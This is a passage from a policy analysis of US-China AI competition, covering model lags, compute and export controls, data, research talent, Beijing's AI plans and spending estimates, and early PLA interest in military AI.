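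By contrast, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says the gap between the top American and Chinese models has "closed almost completely". This is based on a 2.7 percent lead for Anthropic's best model in March 2026, a figure that apparently comes from Arena, a site where users vote between pairs of answers. Most people ask for things that several models do well, so votes can be close even when the models differ a lot on hard problems.

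Kimi K3 compared very differently with American models on the two kinds of measurement. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), K3 beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's tests of building web pages. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test of its hacking skills. On 41 real flaws in browser software, K3 never achieved the most serious result, which was running code of its own choosing on the target. The strongest American models did so for an average of 20 of the 41. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The hacking assessment is more relevant to Schmidt's national-security audience of 2017.

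It is hard to tell whether the lag is growing or shrinking. By Raschka's count, each recent flagship Kimi release trailed by less than the one before. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the length of task a model can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates lasted, open models would catch up within a year, but such trends rarely last, and Mozilla campaigns for open software. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks the gap may be widening because American companies use their own AI to speed up research. Chinese developers had also relied on smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented abroad, and the outputs of American models, which they use as training material. In November 2026 Washington and the American laboratories moved to cut off all three (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as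 models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

### Models that anyone can download

China leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture (Lambert, 2026), lists the most important ones since 2023. Chinese companies made two of the eight from 2023 and 2024, and nine of the ten since then. On 3 December 2026, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, while the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

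Several Chinese companies share the lead. When CAISI tested an earlier Kimi model, it noted that more and more Chinese developers were reaching the open-weight frontier, and the lecture's list includes models from five of them. On this evidence, it looks defensible to say that China met the State Council's goal for 2025, a world-leading level in "some technologies and applications", but not that it became "better than us", as Schmidt paraphrased the goal.

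China's lead is in open-weight models, a category in which the strongest American companies mostly don't compete, since they sell access to their best models and keep the weights private. According to Mozilla, the top four models in one widely used ranking in September 2026 were closed and the next four were open. Willison reported that when Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro that autumn, it came second in a ranking by the same publisher, with 55 points to 58 for Claude Opus 5.5. Raschka, who used a different index from that publisher, ranked it level with a model that was by then two months old.

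### Computing power

Hardware was by far China's weakest driver in Ding's index, at an eighth of the American score, and it is still the weakest. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compares the two countries' leading chip designers. Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about six million. Huawei's flagship is also about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300, so Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly 1/25 of Nvidia's. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

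Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, studied Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI sites. They counted the cooling units on its roofs in satellite images, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and used that to estimate the power supply and the number of chips. Blurred fan blades in one image suggested that the machines were running.

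Huawei's Horinger campus has an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents of computing power. This unit is a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, as ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains. Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest site, but the estimate's wide range (36,000 to 141,000) means the share could be anywhere from 3 to 12 percent. Two other Chinese sites may match Horinger or slightly exceed it. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), the campus should reach 141,000 in early 2028, still far below what Colossus 2 has today.

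Comparing single sites can mislead, because a country could spread its chips over many smaller ones. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, is the best-known source for national shares. The United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the large AI clusters in their data in early 2025, and China had 15 percent. The data covered perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the world's total and may leave out secretive Chinese owners.

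Chinese companies also have remote access to about one million H100-equivalents outside China in 2026, and may have 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to the Russian site ServerNews, which cites the South China Morning Post. One million is about 12 times the computing power at Horinger, and roughly equals that of all the chips Huawei will make this year. Counting only data centers in China therefore understates the computing power Chinese developers can use, at least until Washington blocks this remote access.

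### What the export controls changed

Ding and the State Council were right that China could not make the best chips. But in 2018 a Chinese company with money could buy them from Nvidia. Ding's hardware score did not reflect this access because it measured who sold chips. When US export controls restricted access in October 2022, China's weakness in manufacturing became a shortage for its chip users. Hardly anyone who compared China and the United States in 2018 had allowed for this.

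The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. This indicates roughly how much of the shortage is due to policy. The Council argues for keeping the controls, so it has reason to stress this, but its estimate is consistent with Somala and Bye's figures for Huawei.

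Controls on machinery also prevent SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, from buying the most advanced lithography machines, the ones that print the finest circuits. Somala and Bye do not expect Chinese equivalents until after 2030. Huawei compensates by making chips larger, stacking them, and linking as many as 8,192 into one system. SMIC was already years behind its Taiwanese rival TSMC before the controls, which prolonged the gap. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory also limits Huawei's output. Epoch AI expects the shortage to ease, with Nvidia's lead in usable memory narrowing from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine, so the constraint on Huawei will start to shift from memory to the speed of its individual chips.

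Peak speed somewhat overstates how useful Chinese chips are in practice. Epoch AI describes the software for them as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

The controls' effect on Chinese *models* is less clear. The lag in models shrank after 2022, so the controls did not stop China from catching up, though they may well have slowed it. Liang told an interviewer in 2024 that the embargo on advanced chips was DeepSeek's problem and that money never had been. DW credits the controls with pushing Chinese companies toward cheap, "good enough" open models.

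Allison's remark that brainpower matters more than computing power was half right. Chinese laboratories with a small fraction of America's chips have stayed within months of the frontier, partly through skill and partly by learning from American models, but none has taken the lead that way. Computing power also limits how many people can use a model, and the Council on Foreign Relations expects China's shortage to get worse as demand grows.

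### Data

Lee's tenfold advantage was in records of what Chinese consumers bought, ate and rode. Today's leading models learn from different data. OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020 mostly on text from the public web, which anyone with the computers to process it could collect. Common Crawl, a free web archive where many developers start, is more than two-fifths English and only about a twentieth Chinese. Much of what Chinese people write is inside apps that outsiders can't search. Chinese developers also train on English text, so the shortage of Chinese text is only a small handicap.

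More data is also of little use without more computing power. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind worked out the best balance in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Training takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* the number of word fragments it reads. They found that *D* should be about 20 times *N*. Substituting gives

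6 × *N* × 20*N* = 120*N*²

so a developer who wants to make good use of ten times as much text needs a model ten times as large and about a hundred times the computing power. A country rich in data and short of chips is badly placed under this rule.

User data became even less important when reasoning models arrived. DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 on its own attempts at problems in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and rewarded the correct ones. Matt Sheehan of MacroPolo had seen this possibility in 2019, one of the better predictions of the period. When Chinese companies train on the answers of American models, useful data flows from the United States to China, the opposite of the direction Lee described.

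His argument still holds for products that depend on the behavior of their own users. Having more Chinese shoppers improves recommendations to Chinese shoppers, and this part of his case always had the best support.

Robotics could revive the claim that China has an advantage in data. The web has no archive of how much force a hand needs to open a jar, so developers have to collect such data by steering robots through a task or watching them work. China has far more places to do this. The International Federation of Robotics counted 295,000 new industrial robots there in 2024, more than half the world's total and over eight times the American number. But most of these machines repeat fixed movements, which provide very little useful training data. Caixin Global's summary of the AI Index also reports that robots succeed in only 12 percent of real-world tasks. For now, China's advantage is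 in factories and suppliers, and it is unclear whether this will become an advantage in data.

### Papers and researchers

Field Cady and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute projected in 2019 that China would pass the United States in the most-cited 10 percent of AI papers in 2020 and in the top 1 percent by 2025. A strict test would repeat their count at the same thresholds, but the AI Index uses a narrower group, the hundred most-cited papers of each year. According to its 2025 edition, American institutions contributed to 64 of the hundred for 2021 and 50 for 2023, while the Chinese number rose from 33 to 34. China ranks first in publications, with 41 percent of top papers, according to Caixin Global's summary of the 2026 edition.

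The forecast was right about the direction of change, and its date for the most-cited 1% of papers looks roughly right or slightly early. That makes it more accurate than most forecasts from 2019. But it covered only published papers, and since about 2022 the leading American laboratories have not published many of their most valuable results. China could now lead in citations partly because American laboratories publish less.

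MacroPolo repeated its count of researchers with the 2022 meeting of NeurIPS, the AI conference. The table compares this with its figures for 2019.

| Authors at NeurIPS | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree from the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

China's share of top AI researchers, counted by where they work, more than doubled in three years, and much of the rise must have come from graduates who stayed in China or returned. Among roughly the top 2 percent of researchers, the American lead was much larger, with 57 percent working in the United States and 12 percent in China. Ding's claim that the United States had the better researchers therefore still held in 2022, but he was too confident that its advantage in talent would erode slowly. His expectation of slow erosion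 has been much more accurate for chips.

In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution traced the careers of the researchers on DeepSeek's main papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. American visa policy could not have kept these people away from Chinese laboratories.

### Adoption and Ding's later argument

Ding has since argued that all of these comparisons focus on the wrong thing. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) examines general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, such as electricity and computers. These technologies raise productivity only after ordinary firms reorganize their work around them, which takes decades. Ding therefore argues that a country gains most when such a technology spreads widely through its economy, a process he calls diffusion, and that inventing the technology or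 dominating the industry that sells it matters less.

Ding's cases come from three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century Germany led the world in chemistry, but the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy. Ding credits the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American industry, helped by schools that trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s Japan took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, and Ding attributes this to computing spreading further through the American economy.

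He applied this to China in a 2023 article on its "diffusion deficit". China's average rank was about 14th in the world on indicators of innovation, such as research spending and patents, but about 47th on indicators of diffusion, such as companies' use of information technology and links between universities and industry. If he is right, a Chinese laboratory could match the best American model years before China gained much power from it.

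Lee had also said, for similar reasons, that implementation would matter more than discovery, but he and Ding disagree about whether China is good at implementation. Lee was looking at consumer apps, where Chinese companies had spread mobile payments faster than companies elsewhere. Ding thinks such successes mislead people about the rest of the economy, where factories, hospitals and small firms were slow to adopt even older software.

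Schmidt has moved toward Lee's view. In a *New York Times* essay of August 2025, he and Selina Xu warned that Silicon Valley's fixation on artificial general intelligence could leave the United States behind China in using existing AI. His worry had shifted since 2017 from China building better AI to China making better use of AI roughly as good as America's.

The evidence on adoption is poor and conflicting. China's official internet statistics agency counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, about 36 percent of the population and twice as many as six months earlier. Microsoft estimated that about 16 percent of working-age people in China used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 28 percent in the United States. Microsoft extrapolates partly from the use of its own products, which is unreliable in China because most people there use Chinese ones. The Chinese agency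 counts anyone who has used a generative AI service, but does not measure whether factories run better as a result, and neither figure measures diffusion in Ding's sense.

China benefits from the low price and openness of its models. Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5, and a company can download and adapt it without asking permission. But American and European firms can do the same, so Chinese models may speed up adoption abroad as much as at home. The shortage of chips works against China, because serving a widely used model takes far more computing power than serving a rarely used one. Ding's claim about China is plausible but has not yet been well tested, and his historical cases suggest that a good test may take decades.

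Which early analysts look right depends largely on the measure. If the measure is who has the best model, Schmidt, Lee and Allison were wrong about the dates and Ding was right. If it is how many months China trails the United States, the alarmed forecasts were closer than a reader of the 2018 index would have guessed. The skeptics were right about chips, in good part because of U.S. export controls, and China's record on research papers roughly matched the Allen Institute's projection. The gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays the same. If American models start to improve twice as fast and Chinese models stay seven months behind, the gap in ability will double.

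## Whether Beijing directed and paid for China's AI effort

Many people alarmed by China's 2017 plan assumed that the government could carry it out. Zeng (2020) collected examples in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation*. A 2019 report for the US Congress stated that most analysts saw China's "unified, whole-of-government effort" as an advantage over the United States. The analysts Ives and Holzmann wrote in 2018 that China's top-down approach directed huge amounts of capital and labor at a single target, even at the risk of waste. The futurist Amy Webb described Chinese AI as part of a coordinated attempt to build a new world order under Xi Jinping.

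In this picture, Beijing both decided what China's AI industry would do and paid for most of it. Either claim could be true without the other.

### What the translators thought

DigiChina's translators had already disagreed about the plan in August 2017, in the three-part commentary by Rogier Creemers and colleagues. Creemers called the plan "not a moonshot". He said the American Moon program had one clear goal, whereas the State Council had written something more like a "Santa's list", with little idea of how to achieve what was on it except by spending money. He thought the drafters had included some phrases only to placate parts of the bureaucracy whose consent they needed. But he also warned against dismissing the plan as paperwork, because officials had spent real political capital on it and would put considerable resources into it.

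Paul Triolo and Graham Webster identified the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence, as the part of the government that stood to gain from the plan. The plan tied AI to almost every other notable research program and created an office inside the ministry to promote the plan. They doubted that government scientists and planners would lead China's AI development, because private companies had the data and could pay for the best people. They expected Chinese companies to be among the world leaders in several applications by 2030, though perhaps not because of any government plan.

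Elsa Kania took the document more seriously. She saw it as a detailed agenda with "sustained focus and significant funding", including new university degrees in AI, schemes to recruit scientists from abroad and support for buying foreign companies. She thought China might surpass the United States as a result.

A ministry can write a plan to win influence and still get money for it, so these views are partly compatible. The main disagreement was over whether the plan contained instructions. DigiChina's later *AI Policy and China* takes a position somewhere in between, crediting Chinese officials, businesses and researchers with remarkable efforts since 2017 but suggesting that the plan's specific targets were "educated guesses".

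### The wish list

In *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), Matt Sheehan of MacroPolo turned Creemers's joke into an explanation of how the plan worked. He began with high-speed rail, the project foreigners tended to have in mind. In about a decade, the central government spent around $360 billion on 13,670 miles of track, more than the rest of the world had combined. Central officials planned the network, and state-owned companies built most of it. Sheehan argued that the AI plan looked similar on paper but worked differently.

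The process starts with the plan's list of "focus tasks", which takes up 6,704 words in English, compared with 530 for the strategic goals. The list includes hundreds of things the government would like someone to develop, from smart fisheries to brain-inspired chips. A mayor can find something on it that suits his city, whereas an instruction to make China a world leader gives him little to act on.

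Local officials have a reason to look for AI projects, because the Communist Party evaluates them and decides their promotions, and the State Council has just said that AI matters. They can subsidize companies, buy their products or let them test new technology on city streets. Private companies do the technical work. Beijing hopes that if enough cities produce enough projects, they will add up to national leadership.

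One of Sheehan's examples was a development zone in Nanjing, whose party chief could put 8 billion RMB (about $1.3 billion) into a venture-capital fund for AI and give each company that moved in 5 million RMB for research. A branch of Beijing's police could spend 2.75 million RMB on software for tracking people through security cameras, and no central ministry had to design either project.

The weakest part of this account is the claim that AI projects would help officials win promotion. The party does not publish its criteria for judging officials, so Sheehan had to infer this. The inference is reasonable, since local officials announced a great many such projects, but they might have done so simply to attract business.

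Sheehan made exceptions for chips and military technology, where the central government gave much more direct orders. He also expected corruption and waste, probably worth tens of billions of dollars. He thought the method suited the plan's economic targets better than its scientific ones. Subsidies can speed up the sale of a technology that already works. But deep learning had come from a few researchers in a neglected part of the field, and more money would not necessarily produce the next breakthrough.

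### Provinces and cities

Jeffrey Ding had listed the "top-down and monolithic" picture of China's AI effort among his four myths. In a later essay for the British foundation Nesta, he noted that provincial and local governments accounted for 59 percent of China's public spending on science and technology in 2015–2016, up from 48 percent in 2007–2011. By the end of 2018, more than 20 provinces had issued at least 30 policies to support AI.

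Their targets for the core AI industry did not add up to the national plan's target, according to *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2024) by Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh.

| Core AI industry, billion RMB | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| National target | 150 | 400 |
| Sum of the provincial targets | 432 | 704 |

Ding added up the 2020 targets of only 13 of China's 31 provincial-level governments and got 429 billion. Zeng added up 11 and got 344 billion. Zeng lists the same target for Sichuan and Beijing, although Ding points out that Beijing had more than 20 times as many AI firms. If a central planner had divided up the work, Ding's total would not have been nearly three times the national target.

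Zeng went further than Sheehan or Ding and called the strategy "a loose slogan". He argued that Beijing kept it vague so that local governments and companies could attach their own interests to it. They then competed for engineers, investors and subsidies, and even to get famous entrepreneurs to attend their AI conferences. He also thought the push for AI came from the bottom up. In 2015 and 2016, 14 provinces issued 20 AI plans between them, and after the national strategy came out in July 2017, some simply relabeled what they were already doing.

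Zeng has strong evidence for competition but weaker evidence for the sequence. He counts Guangdong's 2016 plan for "intelligent manufacturing" as an early AI plan, but the central government had issued its own plan on that subject in 2012. The word "slogan" also fits badly with the industry ministry's December 2017 action plan, which specified how accurately software should recognize faces.

To study how the national plan spread through the provinces, Khanal and colleagues collected 580 provincial policy documents on AI from 2017 to 2022 and counted certain terms in the main plans. The national plan refers to competition or competitiveness 14 times and to national security eight times. All the provincial plans together refer to competition or competitiveness 11 times and to national security four times. The competition Anhui wrote about was with other Chinese provinces.

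The researchers then used fuzzy-set qualitative comparative analysis, a method for small numbers of cases, to look for the traits of the provinces that responded most strongly. They scored each province from 0 to 1 on how far it belonged to groups such as "provinces with strong AI companies", and searched for combinations of traits that nearly always accompanied a given response. The four traits were the strength of a province's AI companies, the strength of its universities and research institutes, its income per head, and its political weight in Beijing.

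By May 2023, 24 of the 31 provinces had issued a long-term plan citing the national one. Strong companies, strong research and political weight helped explain which provinces issued one, but income did not. Richer provinces did tend to follow up with more policies.

The results on speed are harder to accept. The method identifies Anhui as one of four provinces that responded quickly because of their companies and political weight, yet by the paper's own figures Anhui took 623 days, longer than 17 of the 24 provinces. The simple counts are more convincing, and they show that provinces took up AI without adopting Beijing's reasons for pursuing it.

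An article from the Jamestown Foundation (2025), a Washington research group, gives the central government a larger role. It argues that Xi put the plan into operation in October 2018, when he called AI a strategic lever in the global contest over technology and demanded breakthroughs in theory. Chinese officials study speeches like this for instructions. But the article dates Xi's next major intervention to April 2025, six and a half years later, which is a long gap if he was running the program.

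The state also influenced privately owned companies. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, found that state investors typically hold minority stakes in AI firms and influence strategy through board seats and preferred shares, while the founders often run the business. Local governments mostly steer firms with subsidies. Cheng and Lim relied on public documents, which they acknowledge cannot show every channel of influence.

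Beijing has used its power over technology companies most visibly to restrain them, which does not show that it can tell them how to make a discovery. It cracked down on the big internet companies from 2020, and in 2023 its internet regulator delayed the wide release of chatbots for eight months. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle in which the leadership loosens control when it feels behind or the economy is weak, and tightens it when it feels confident.

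### The $150 billion mistake

The best-known figure for Chinese government spending on AI, one trillion RMB (about $150 billion), is actually the plan's 2030 target for the core AI industry's gross output, roughly what the companies produce and sell in a year. If a hospital pays a startup 10 million RMB for software that reads X-rays, the industry's output rises by 10 million, whether or not the government funds the hospital. In principle, China could reach the target without any government spending.

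The confusion between the planned size of China's AI industry and the amount China would invest began within a day. Pachal (2017) wrote in *China thinks it can build better AI than Google*, on the website Mashable, that China was "willing to bet $150 billion" on AI, although his next paragraph correctly described the creation of a $150 billion industry. An article from Brookings, a Washington think tank, left out the industry and said that China had "a national goal of investing $150 billion in AI". In its summary of a March 2019 panel, Brookings again wrote that China had committed to investing that sum.

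A second figure, $70 billion, had a better source, but its meaning changed in a similar way. In July 2018 VeraLinn Jamieson, a US Air Force general, estimated that total spending on AI systems in China had been $12 billion in 2017 and would reach at least $70 billion by 2020. She did not say that the government would spend the money or that it was for research, and she did not publish her method. A year later an opinion article in *The Hill* compared her $70 billion with the $4 billion that the Pentagon planned to spend on AI research, as if the two measured the same thing. In March 2020 *The Japan Times* still used the figure in a passage about China's state-directed approach.

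Gregory Allen of the Center for a New American Security was more careful in *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019). He acknowledged that China did not disclose its total spending, but wrote that it was "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars". He noted that at least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion RMB, or about $14.7 billion. Such pledges are poor evidence of spending. Tianjin announced a fund of about that size, but according to Ding, a study by the Institute for Defense Analyses found that the announcement did not appear to describe an annual sum, a research budget or even an actual outlay.

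### What the government spent

In *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (December 2019), Acharya and Arnold of CSET tried to estimate how much the Chinese government actually spent on AI research and development. They started from the finance ministry's accounts for 2018, which divide science spending into broad categories but do not mention AI, so they had to estimate AI's share of each category.

The estimate for basic research was based on grants from the National Natural Science Foundation, China's largest funder of such work. Grants that matched search terms such as "machine learning" made up 3.1 percent of the foundation's grant money. In the foundation's own statistics, AI received 1.2 percent, or 3.2 percent with automation included. The final estimate of AI's share was 1 to 3 percent.

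The estimate for applied research and development drew on 40 calls for proposals from the National Key R&D Programs, covering 594 projects. Of these, 22 concerned AI on a strict definition, and 85 on a generous one that included robotics and "smart" infrastructure. Adjusted for the size of each program, AI's estimated share was 3 to 10 percent.

The estimate of military spending on AI research was mostly guesswork. The accounts contained 308.8 billion RMB of science spending with no stated purpose. Acharya and Arnold supposed that all of it might be military, that 60 percent of it went to research, and that 1 to 10 percent of the research money went to AI.

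| Public research spending, 2018 | Total, billion RMB | AI's share | AI spending, billion RMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 |
| Applied research and development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 |
| Military research | up to 185 | 1–10% | 1.8–19 |
| All AI research (rounded) | | | 13.5–57.5 |

The total comes to between $2.0 billion and $8.4 billion. Acharya and Arnold meant this only as an order of magnitude, a few billion dollars and at most something closer to ten. Public research spending of every kind, including the guess at military spending, was about $90 billion, so even $20 billion for AI would have been more than a fifth of that. Nothing in the grants or the calls for proposals suggests such a large share.

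The United States planned to spend about $1 billion on civilian AI research and $4 billion on military AI research in 2020, so the Chinese and US governments were spending on the same scale. MIT Technology Review observed that most people in Washington believed the opposite.

The estimate leaves out "guidance funds", in which a government body puts in some money, invites private investors and state companies to add more, and uses the fund to buy shares in businesses. Acharya and Arnold found 48 funds with a possible interest in AI and combined targets of $628 billion. Chinese guidance funds as a whole had raised no more than a third of what they announced, and most spend their capital over periods of up to ten years. On generous assumptions, the 48 funds put $2 billion to $8 billion into AI businesses in 2018. Adding this to the research estimate, with every assumption at its highest, gives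 a total of about $16 billion. Allen's "tens of billions" could still be right if his sentence refers to several years of spending on all of China's technology plans, but not if it refers to annual spending on AI research.

The estimate's main weakness is that it extrapolates from a small sample. In a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Colvin, Liu and colleagues (2020) thought that outsiders could examine only about 10 percent of China's civilian research spending in any detail, according to CSET. If the other 90 percent favored AI much more heavily, the estimate would be too low.

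It also covers only 2018. Asia Business Outlook, a trade magazine, puts the government's more recent contribution at up to $56 billion but does not explain what the figure includes. Chips probably make up a good part of any such total. The national chip fund, the clearest case of spending directed from the center, raised 138.7 billion RMB in its first round, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, according to ChinaTalk's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. The master-plan picture is broadly accurate for chips, yet they remain the part of AI in which China is furthest behind.

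### Results against the targets

By official figures, China passed the plan's industry targets. At the end of December 2025, the industry ministry put the core AI industry at more than one trillion RMB, according to Xinhua's *China core AI industry scale exceeds 1 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025). Within a month, it raised the figure to an estimated 1.2 trillion, according to Caixin's *China's AI Industry Tops $172 Billion as Manufacturing Integration Accelerates* (2026). That is three times the 2025 target and more than the 2030 target.

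Few people expected this in 2019. Zeng found that one widely cited Chinese report put the core industry at 57 billion RMB that year, and that forecasts for 2020 ranged from 40 billion to 160 billion, mostly far below the target of 150 billion. To reach 1.2 trillion in 2025, the industry would have had to grow by about 66 percent a year for six years. The boom that followed ChatGPT explains some of this growth, but officials are probably also counting more things as AI.

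Official labels have become looser since 2017. Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) gives the same 1.2 trillion as the size of the whole AI industry, citing a research institute under the same ministry. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) puts that city's AI industry alone at more than 550 billion RMB. This would be nearly half the national total, although an earlier estimate that Ding cites put only 15 percent of China's AI firms in Shanghai.

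Companies have also had reasons to apply the AI label loosely. According to a 2018 Deloitte report quoted by Zeng, "90% or even 99%" of Chinese AI companies were fake, and some had been set up to collect subsidies. That range is an expression of disgust rather than a measurement, but it is a reason to be careful with official counts of AI companies, which now exceed 6,600.

The ministry's institute also reported that applications made up 55 percent of the industry. If none of them belong in the core, roughly 540 billion RMB remains, which is above the 2025 target but only about half the 2030 target. China therefore probably met its 2025 target. Whether it has already met the 2030 target depends on what counts as AI.

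### Whether the plan made the difference

Meeting a target does not show that the plan caused the growth. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* (September 2025), Sheehan, who was a journalist and analyst during the period, credited the plan with a surge of startups and a larger base of researchers. He recalled talking to entrepreneurs, investors and students after it came out. He also conceded that nobody can fully separate a policy's effect from an industry's existing momentum, and that officials sometimes use such plans to take credit for what was already happening.

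The national plan's effect is hard to isolate, partly because the State Council issued it to the whole country at once, leaving no part of China to serve as a comparison. Comparing provinces by how they responded is also unreliable, because places that already had strong companies and universities were more likely to write plans. Local plans and policies may have mattered little. The city of Beijing had 43 percent of China's AI firms, by the estimate that Ding cites, but was the last to issue a long-term plan under the national one, in May 2023. Guangxi, one of the poorer regions, responded within nine months and issued 20 AI policies to Beijing's 13, but did not become a center of AI.

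Beijing's plan was also not enough by itself to sustain private investment. Sheehan reports that private investment in Chinese AI companies peaked in 2021 at about $25 billion in 974 deals. By 2024 it had fallen to $8.6 billion in 510 deals, although the plan was still in force and investment in the rest of the world was climbing steeply. Sheehan blames the crackdown on internet companies, the Covid lockdowns, the departure of funds that invested in dollars, and a loss of trust in the government. To the extent that the plan worked, it seems to have done so because it came when investors and local governments had plenty of money and expected to make more.

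Sheehan increasingly suspects that China's technology boom between 2010 and 2020 was at least as much a product of its general economic boom as a cause of it.

### The "AI+" policy

The State Council used the same method again in its "AI+" policy of 26 August 2025, whose name recalls the "Internet+" campaign. The policy names six priority areas, including science, industry and public services, and makes many specific suggestions for them. Some are more promising than others, and they range from using AI in medical diagnosis to using it in philosophy research. The government issued a follow-up policy for the energy sector within about two weeks.

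Sheehan now describes such policies as "call-and-response", in which the leadership announces a priority and officials and companies respond however they can. The numerical targets are again hard to check. AI devices, agents and applications are to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Sheehan asked several people, some with legal or policy backgrounds in China, whether the rate applied to the six areas or the whole economy, and got different answers.

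He doubts the method will work as well this time. Local governments used to raise money by selling land, and that income has shrunk along with the housing market. Government revenue has fallen from about 25 percent of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19 percent in 2025. Investors are warier, and putting AI into a factory is much harder than connecting a restaurant to a payment app.

On the other hand, Sheehan writes that richer cities can still afford to experiment, and that the policy gives officials elsewhere political cover to try inexpensive measures, such as opening up public data. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, is one of the richer cities. China Daily reports that the city is offering 10 billion RMB in vouchers for computing power over four years, and grants of up to 50 million RMB per project.

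The official figures do not yet settle the question. In March 2026 the industry minister said that more than 30 percent of larger manufacturers were using AI at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). In December 2026 an official of the same ministry again put the share at more than 30 percent, and the core industry at more than 1.2 trillion RMB, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). Neither figure has visibly changed after a year of the new policy, though both are minimums, so there could have been some growth.

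## What China's military wanted from AI

Defense is one of the six main tasks in the 2017 plan, which covers it in a single paragraph that mentions no weapon, budget or date. The State Council asked for AI to support command decisions, war-gaming and military equipment. It put the task under military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology and resources between civilian and military bodies. Research institutes, universities, companies and arms makers were to consult one another regularly, and technology was to move both into and out of military laboratories.

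The Central Military Commission, not the State Council, commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. The commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, had published no AI strategy of its own, so Western analysts had to work out the PLA's aims from what its officers, engineers and suppliers wrote and said.

### Intelligentization

Kania, one of the plan's translators, made the most thorough early attempt to work out what China's military wanted from AI. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017) drew on Chinese news reports, official plans, military journals, technical papers and patents, and on conversations with PLA academics. The Center for a New American Security published it in November 2017.

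Her main subject was intelligentization, which Chinese officers treat as the last of three stages of military modernization. CNAS (2024) defines the first stage, mechanization, as fielding modern equipment, and the second, informatization, as linking that equipment to networks such as GPS. For example, a mechanized army has tanks, an informatized army also knows where all its tanks are, and an intelligentized army has software that recommends where to send them.

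The PLA had come late to informatization, and Kania found officers worried that AI would open another "generational gap" between them and the US military. They also hoped to use AI to get ahead. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who directed the Central Military Commission's science and technology arm, warned that "whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted" and expected AI to bring about a profound military revolution.

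Many of these ideas came from the United States. PLA researchers had studied Deep Green, a Pentagon research program of the mid-2000s meant to predict how a battle might develop and generate options for the commander. They had also followed the Third Offset, the Pentagon's strategy for keeping the American military lead through AI and robotics. Robert Work had promoted that strategy as deputy defense secretary, and in doing so had probably helped to arouse the Chinese interest that worried him. That same month, he was calling for a Sputnik-style response to China.

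AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol impressed the PLA. The Central Military Commission's Joint Staff Department concluded that AI had "tremendous potential" in operational command, and one commentary likened the Go board to a battlefield. The comparison is weak because both Go players see the whole board and a program can practice by playing millions of games against itself, while commanders see only part of a battle and have few wars to learn from. Kania reported that PLA researchers knew about this problem. They lacked good data on their own forces and had even less on an opponent's.

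She found research on five kinds of military application.

| Application | An example from Kania's report |
|---|---|
| Unmanned vehicles and missiles | A state electronics company flew a swarm of 67 small drones in 2016 and one of 119 in 2017 |
| Intelligence analysis | The speech-recognition company iFlytek was apparently working with the PLA on a voice system |
| War-gaming and training | An AI program beat human teams 7 to 1 in a national war-gaming final in September 2017 |
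| Cyber and electronic warfare | A PLA university developed ways to detect network attacks with machine learning |
| Command decisions | A team at the National University of Defense Technology had given some units an experimental planning system by December 2015 |

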